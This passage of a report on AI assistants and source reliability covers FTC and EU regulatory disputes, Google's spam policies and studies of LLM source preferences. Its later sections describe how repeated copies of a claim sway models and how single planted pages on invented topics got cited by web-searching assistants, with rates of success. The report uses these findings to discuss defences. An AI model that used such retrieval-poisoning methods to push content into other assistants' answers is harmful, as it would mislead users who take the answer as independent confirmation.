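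Those are the things NewsGuard rates, so the settlement could hurt it more than the demand for records did. A similar condition already applied to Omnicom, which had merged with Interpublic. Havas later also agreed to an order, which a court approved. According to the FTC, all of the industry's "Big Six" are now under such orders.

The courts haven't settled whether the FTC acted lawfully towards NewsGuard. In April, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agency while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in June it argued that the FTC was restricting its speech by imposing a financial burden, as MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reported. At the latest reported hearing, on 6 October, the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about the harm NewsGuard had suffered, according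 to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, did better in a similar case. A judge blocked the FTC's demand for the group's records because it was probably retaliatory, and the appeals court voted two to one against suspending that decision, according to Notice & Comment.

### What a developer risks

The FTC alleges that competing advertising agencies agreed on common standards. If one developer independently licensed outlet ratings for an assistant, that would be harder to describe as collusion. If several large AI companies adopted the same list through an industry body, their conduct would much more closely resemble what the FTC alleges.

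Customers can also get drawn into an investigation of the supplier. The FTC asked NewsGuard to identify its customers and hand over its communications with them. FTC staff later narrowed one of the requests to customers that use the reliability ratings, a group that could include AI companies.

An investigation can burden a supplier even without a penalty. NewsGuard produced 41,183 pages of documents and said that its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. A developer who depends on one such supplier could lose it, or the supplier could soften its ratings to avoid trouble. An assistant that relies on several kinds of evidence about a source would be less exposed to both risks.

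The FTC (2026) has also addressed AI companies directly, in a policy statement proposed on 1 July 2026. It argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. As Inside Privacy (2026) explains, the theory is that people expect AI systems to be designed for accuracy and objectivity, so a company misleads them if it secretly designs its system for something else. A prominent disclosure could reduce the company's liability, but a sentence buried in the terms of service wouldn't. The comment period ended on 31 July.

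A developer can't be sure that officials will accept its description of its own standard. A rule favouring accurate sources seems safe because users expect accuracy, but NewsGuard describes its ratings in the same way, and Ferguson regards them as political.

The proposal might also discourage developers from correcting bias, because it targets intentional steering and is more lenient about inaccuracies caused by the limits of the technology. If an assistant picked up a preference for certain outlets in training, a developer who left that preference alone might face less legal risk than one who wrote a rule to correct it.

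EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argues that the policy would violate the First Amendment by letting a government agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that disclaimers make this worse. The objection applies whichever party is in power. If the government can penalise an assistant for relying on newspapers it disapproves of, publishing the rule protects the developer only while officials approve of that rule.

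### A published standard or a learned one

Publishing a standard is still sensible protection in the United States for now, though not a guarantee. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit interprets the FTC's approach as letting a platform set its own rules if it publishes them and applies them consistently. It also warns that commissioners whom the president can remove at will are likely to follow the president's priorities, so the approach could change.

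A stronger argument is that publishers and users can challenge a rule they can read. If an assistant never cites a small medical charity because a written rule requires named authors, the charity can add its authors' names or argue that the requirement is unfair. If the cause is an association the model learned from billions of pages, the charity has no rule to meet or dispute, and the developer may not know the problem exists.

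Asking a model which sources it prefers doesn't reliably show which ones it will choose. Khan and colleagues compared models' answers about sources with the models' choices in practice, and the match varied widely between models and types of source. When asked directly, for example, GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour outlets with fewer followers on X, but it gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles.

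Learned preferences can also change unintentionally. Khan and colleagues found markedly different preferences among sources in two models built from the same base, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One had ordinary training in following instructions, and the other was trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model. A developer who improves a model's reasoning could therefore change which newspapers it favours without knowing it.

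There are also arguments against a published standard. A model's learned judgement is more flexible than a rule, as the results for medical journals show, and nobody could write down everything a model has learned about thousands of publishers. A published standard is also easier to criticise. NewsGuard's ratings attracted the FTC's attention partly because people could see them and object to them. And if many assistants shared a fixed rule, they would all repeat its mistakes, whereas models with different preferences might make different ones. That benefit looks small, since the larger models in the experiments mostly preferred the same outlets.

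A developer can combine the two by publishing a standard for what counts as good evidence and having the model apply it using what it has learned. The developer should then test whether the model follows the standard, using swapped labels like those in the AllSides experiment, and publish the results. If the model doesn't follow the standard, publishing it would mislead the public about why the model favours some sources over others.

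### Letting users or countries choose

Khan and colleagues suggest letting users adjust or override a model's source preferences to suit their own judgements of whom to trust. This is clearly right for many choices. Someone might want more independent blogs, fewer paywalled articles, or restaurant reviews by local people. Someone who follows politics might want to hear first from commentators who share their values. The assistant can meet all of these preferences without saying anything false.

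The argument is weaker for questions of fact. A user's choice to select only websites that sell lemon-based cancer cures doesn't make lemons an effective treatment. Yang and Menczer's experiment suggests that letting users give the assistant a political side could also leave each side with different accounts of the facts.

Some people would object that this makes the developer the judge of truth for everyone else. This is a fair objection because developers make mistakes and sometimes know less than users. A reasonable compromise is to let users add any source and have the assistant report its contents accurately. If the source contradicts strong evidence on a matter that could hurt someone, the assistant should add that evidence. The user can still believe the source, but will also know about the evidence against it.

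Countries also have a good claim to decide some things. A government knows its own voting rules and which medicines it has licensed, and societies reasonably differ on privacy and offensive language. But a government that could choose the sources for every answer could choose only those that never criticise it. The White House's chatbot, which relies only on official sources, shows how government control of sources could affect health advice even in a country with a free press.

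If a law forces the developer to exclude certain publishers in one country, the assistant should tell users there that sources are missing, where it legally can. Users can then look elsewhere, perhaps by asking in another language.

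## How publishers imitate the signs of quality

Raters usually can't observe quality directly, so they look for signs of it, such as a named author with relevant qualifications. Once those signs are public and bring in visitors, publishers can find it much easier to add the signs to a page than to improve its quality.

Suppose 80% of reliable medical sites name a qualified author, but only 20% of unreliable ones do. If half of all medical sites are reliable, finding a qualified author raises the chance that a site is reliable from 50% to 80%. Now suppose three-quarters of the unreliable sites without an author invent one. Then 80% of both kinds of site appear to name a qualified author, so finding one leaves the chance at 50%. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal when people start aiming at the measure.

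### What each sign costs to fake

Unreliable publishers have a reason to fake a sign of quality whenever it earns them more than it costs. The cost depends mostly on how many other people they have to fool or persuade.

| Sign of quality | Cost of faking it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Contact page, "About us" page, tidy layout | Almost nothing | The publisher controls all of it |
| Author's name, photograph and biography | Almost nothing | Software can invent them |
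| Long, fluent text with references | Low | Language models write it cheaply, and real papers are easy to list |
| Customer reviews on other sites | Moderate | Some review sites look for fakes |
| Medical licence or university post | High | A register or an employer can deny it |
| Coverage by independent publications | High | Other people have to risk their own names |
| Original reporting or measurements | High, if anyone checks | Witnesses, documents and repeat tests can contradict it |
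| Years of accurate claims | Very high | The easiest way to get such a record is to be accurate |

These are rough judgements, and how hard each sign is to fake changes over time. Effort and polish are weaker evidence than they were before language models. Original reporting is near the bottom of the table only because other people can check it. If nobody does, inventing an interview is no harder than inventing an author.

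Signs that are easy to imitate can still help an assistant reject pages. Suppose 99% of reliable medical sites disclose who runs them, and 90% of unreliable ones do too. A disclosure is then almost no evidence of reliability, but a missing one is ten times as common among unreliable sites. Google's rule that a medical site gets the Lowest rating if it gives no information about who runs it is therefore sensible, as long as nobody treats a disclosure as a reason to trust the site.

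### Four abuses in the guidelines

The signs that are harder to produce have a different weakness. A publisher can sometimes buy or rent a reputation that would take years to build. Two of the four abuses below work this way. Google added the last three to its spam policies in March 2024 and aligned the rater guidelines with those policies in January 2025.

- **Fake author profiles** give a page an invented creator or invented credentials. For example, a site might publish machine-written articles about diabetes under the name and portrait of a doctor who doesn't exist.
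- **Expired domain abuse** means buying a web address that its owner has given up, in order to profit from its old reputation. A supplement seller might take over the former address of a medical charity.
- **Site reputation abuse** means placing another company's pages on an established site to exploit that site's standing. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a reputable medical website that hosts a poor page promoting online casinos.
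- **Scaled content abuse** means producing large numbers of pages mainly to attract search traffic, with little value for readers. A company might generate a page for every combination of a common medicine and a food, without checking any of them.

Reputation research should expose most invented doctors, because nobody else has heard of them. It works less well against the second and third abuses, where the reputation is real but belongs to someone else. A rater who looks up the charity will find years of praise for the previous owners.

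Google introduced E-A-T years before it warned about invented experts and borrowed reputations, and the warnings concern the same qualities. This is consistent with a contest between Google and publishers who imitate signs of quality. It doesn't prove that the guidelines caused the imitation, because people falsely claimed to be doctors long before search engines existed.

### The dispute over site reputation abuse

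The rule on site reputation abuse has caused the most trouble, because Google can classify as spam an arrangement that a newspaper considers ordinary business.

After Google introduced the rule in March 2024, some sites pointed out that they supervised the outside company's work or owned part of it. Google rejected that defence in November in *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), saying that "no amount of first-party involvement" changes the nature of the content. Freelance articles and properly marked affiliate links don't break the rule by themselves. A violation requires an attempt to exploit the host's ranking, so it depends partly on the publisher's motive. Google says it doesn't simply accept a site's own account of how it produced the content.

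Google enforces the rule through manual actions, in which a human reviewer penalises part of a site. Enforcement reached Germany in January 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) describes a search for discount codes that used to bring up many news websites, but whose top results contained no third-party content after enforcement began.

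Publishers objected that Google was punishing legitimate business. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are normal sources of income for news organisations, and that a manual action could remove one from search almost overnight. RTÉ reported that the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission in April 2025.

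The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, a European Union law on large online platforms (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). The law requires Google to give publishers access to its search engine on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms (SCL, 2025, *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*). The same terms apply to ranking, according to Tech Policy Press. A breach can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

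Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation "misguided" and says a German court has already dismissed a similar claim. Its main example is a dishonest payday lender that pays a respected website to publish the lender's pages. Readers then think the pages come from the respected website, and Google's software treats them that way too.

Other critics thought the Commission was defending the wrong publishers. PPC Land quotes a writer named Lofgren, who estimated that Forbes Marketplace made $300 million to $400 million a year from this practice. PPC Land complained that the Commission had not opened an investigation into the traffic that small independent sites lost in Google's other updates.

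*Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (Singh, 2026) reports that Google offered changes in May 2026 and that the Commission asked interested parties for comments. This led to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August. Since 30 August, manual actions under the rule have not affected the results people see in the European Economic Area (EEA: the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), though penalties continue everywhere else. In the EEA, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks independently. Publishers can still ask Google to reconsider, and eligible ones can then take a dispute to mediation.

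*Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a penalty pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation only removes the benefit of the host's reputation. The same page can now rank well in one region and badly in another.

A Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor its replacement, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*. Google calls the change an adjustment. The Commission doesn't appear to have formally closed the case, so it may still fine Google.

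Judging hosted content separately from its host seems the better rule for an assistant, whatever its merits for search, because nobody has to determine the publisher's motive. If a newspaper hosts a review of diet pills written by a marketing company, the assistant needs to know that the newsroom didn't write it. It can then judge the review on the marketing company's record. The drawback is that somebody has to work out which content the newsroom produced, and a publisher can deliberately make that hard to tell.

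### Repeating a claim

An assistant that reads several pages at once can be misled more simply, because one person can make a claim look widely supported by publishing it more than once.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models from four families resolve contradictions between sources. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of invented people, places and things, so the models couldn't know the answer from training. Each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed the descriptions to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals, and asked each model to choose between the two details. They presented every pair in both orders.

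For each pair, they measured how much naming the sources changed the model's answer:

source preference = P(first answer, with sources named) − P(first answer, without sources)

All the models preferred a claim with a source to one without. Overall, they preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When they were also given the option of replying that the question couldn't be answered, most models still usually picked a side, although they had no good grounds for doing so.

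The researchers then set a government source against social media in three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Number of users behind it | Average change in preference | Did the models switch to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, each from a different user | Two | 33.9 points | Yes, all 13 |
| One copy, with both users named above it | Two | 6.2 points | No |
| Two copies, both from the same user | One | 30.0 points | Yes, all 13 |

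The models responded strongly to the extra copy, which could not add evidence, and hardly at all to the extra user, who could. In the leg cramps example, a trial's press release appearing on five websites would probably have swayed them.

Instructions to assess the sources' credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues had more success with further training. They trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on pairs in which one description appeared twice. The training penalised the copy for departing from the answers the original model gave when each description appeared once.

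Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source was set against an unattributed claim, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The reduction was 78.3% when the government source was set against social media. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals, so what the model learned carried over to other kinds of source.

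The researchers tried this correction on only one model, and the tests allowed no step-by-step reasoning. Larger current models may do better. A model that learns to discount repeated text may also overcorrect and discount two witnesses who independently report the same thing. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates would be neither simple nor always appropriate in a real system, where the source of each copy matters.

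### Questions on which little has been published

Repetition matters when sources disagree. In a data void, a dishonest publisher may face no competition at all.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with 56 harmless, invented topics in business, health, law, politics and technology. The researchers published a single page about each topic. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the topics in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 answers.

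The invented page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a citation. The website's standing made the most difference. Pages on a long-established site appeared in 56% of answers, pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google appeared in 29%, and pages on new sites they had not submitted appeared in none. Signs of quality on the page itself made no detectable difference, but only ten pages lacked them, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

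This suggests that an imitator gains more from an established domain than from a good imitation of careful writing, which is a reason to take expired domains and rented sections seriously. It doesn't show that assistants trusted the established site more. They may have found its pages more easily, since the site differed from the others in several ways.

Of the 149 answers that used the invented material, only 26.8% included a warning, such as a note that nobody else had confirmed the claim. The proportion was 16% for neutral questions and 41% for sceptical ones, but the study found no reliable evidence that sceptical users were less likely to get the invented material.

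The 31% figure overstates how often an assistant would mislead someone, because it includes answers with warnings and answers that only listed the page. About 22% of all the answers used the material without a warning. The questions also contained the invented terms or claims, so they resemble questions from people who have already heard the story and want to check it. Dishonest publishers often want to reach these people, who may take the assistant's answer as independent confirmation. Newer ChatGPT and Gemini models have been released since the experiment.

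### Writing only to rank

Publishers can weaken a standard without lying. In *CHASE*, a simulation published by Gao, Su and colleagues in August 2026, the imitators were told not to invent facts.

The simulation covered six areas, including shopping, news and debates, with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents per query. It ran for 20 rounds, each with these steps:

1. A Gemini model ranked the documents for each query.
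2. A statistical model compared the top 10% with the rest on 25 features, such as length and readability, and picked the five that best distinguished the winners.
3. A GPT model rewrote some of the losing documents to resemble the winners on those five features. On average, about 29% of the losers took part in each round.

At the start and after every fifth round, a Claude model judged the documents' accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

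In all six areas, resembling the winners became a worse guide to quality, with the correlation between the two falling by 0.018 to 0.107. In news, for example, it fell from a weak 0.16 to 0.06. When the researchers replaced the winners' features with randomly chosen targets, the correlation fell much less in news and hardly changed or rose slightly in shopping and debates. This suggests that pursuing rankings, rather than rewriting in general, probably caused the decline.

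The pages mostly didn't get worse, and in shopping they improved slightly, but the winning features became less useful for telling good pages from bad ones, as with the named authors on medical sites. A developer who monitored only average page quality would therefore have missed the problem.

CHASE leaves out much of what happens on the real web. The ranking model never changed and the writers received unusually clear information about what was winning, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in practice. Nobody set out to deceive, which probably made it smaller. The result is reasonable evidence that imitation can weaken a standard, but it doesn't show how quickly this would happen to Google or an assistant.

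### Keeping parts of the standard private

A developer could make imitation harder by not publishing the whole standard. Google already keeps its ratings and the details of its ranking software private. Search Engine Journal reported that in August Google also shortened its list of examples of site reputation abuse and noted that the list was not exhaustive.

Keeping ranking criteria secret protects against imitation less than it seems to. The writers in CHASE never saw the ranking model's criteria but worked them out from the results. Honest publishers also can't meet or challenge an unpublished rule, and keeping one could attract the Federal Trade Commission's attention.

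A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria but not the checks. Tax authorities publish the tax rules without announcing whose accounts they will inspect. A developer could similarly say that an author's credentials must be real, without saying which authors it will look up or how.

### Checking reputation off the page

Researching a publisher's reputation exposes the easiest imitations, such as invented doctors, but it requires extra searches and favors established publishers. To deal with borrowed reputations, the assistant should also check who wrote the page itself and whether the people who earned the site's reputation still run it. A sudden change of subject, such as a charity's website starting to sell supplements, is a good reason to check.

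### Requiring independent corroboration

Suppose a dishonest publisher has a 10% chance of getting a false claim onto any one respected website. If an assistant requires the claim to appear on two websites whose editors decide independently, the chance falls to 1%. If the same company runs both websites, the chance may still be 10%. The rule works only if the assistant can tell who controls each source, and Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that models give this too little weight.

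A strict rule requiring more than one source for each claim would have kept every invented page out of the answers in Guerra and colleagues' experiment, because each claim had only one source. The experiment didn't test several pages that supported each other, which would be a harder case.

Requiring corroboration for everything would count against true claims that only one source has reported so far. An exposé first appears in one newspaper, and a neighbour may be the only person who saw a tree across the road. The requirement would also favour large news stories over local ones. An assistant could require corroboration when an error would do serious harm. Otherwise, it could report the claim and state plainly that it found only one source, which most of the answers in the experiment did not do.

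### Revising often

Google changes its defences frequently. Its public log lists three spam updates in 2026 by the end of August, in addition to broader ranking updates. Frequent revision shortens how long a successful imitation works. It also addresses the main weakness of the ranking model in CHASE, which was that the model stayed the same for 20 rounds.

But honest publishers also have to keep up with the revisions. A newspaper with a search marketing department can adapt within days, while a hobbyist who tests air purifiers may not notice the change until after losing visitors. Frequent revision can therefore reward the publishers who follow the standard most closely, who aren't always the most reliable. Each revision also requires retesting the assistant and makes it harder to tell whether its sources have improved or only the scoring has changed.

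A developer could limit these costs by revising a sign only when it no longer helps distinguish accurate pages from inaccurate ones. Every few months, experts could check the facts on a random sample of pages without relying on the signs, then count how often each sign appears on accurate and inaccurate pages. If named authors are equally common on both, the assistant should stop giving credit for them. The experts' time would be expensive, but they would need to check only a few hundred pages. Publishers couldn't prepare for the test without making their pages more accurate.
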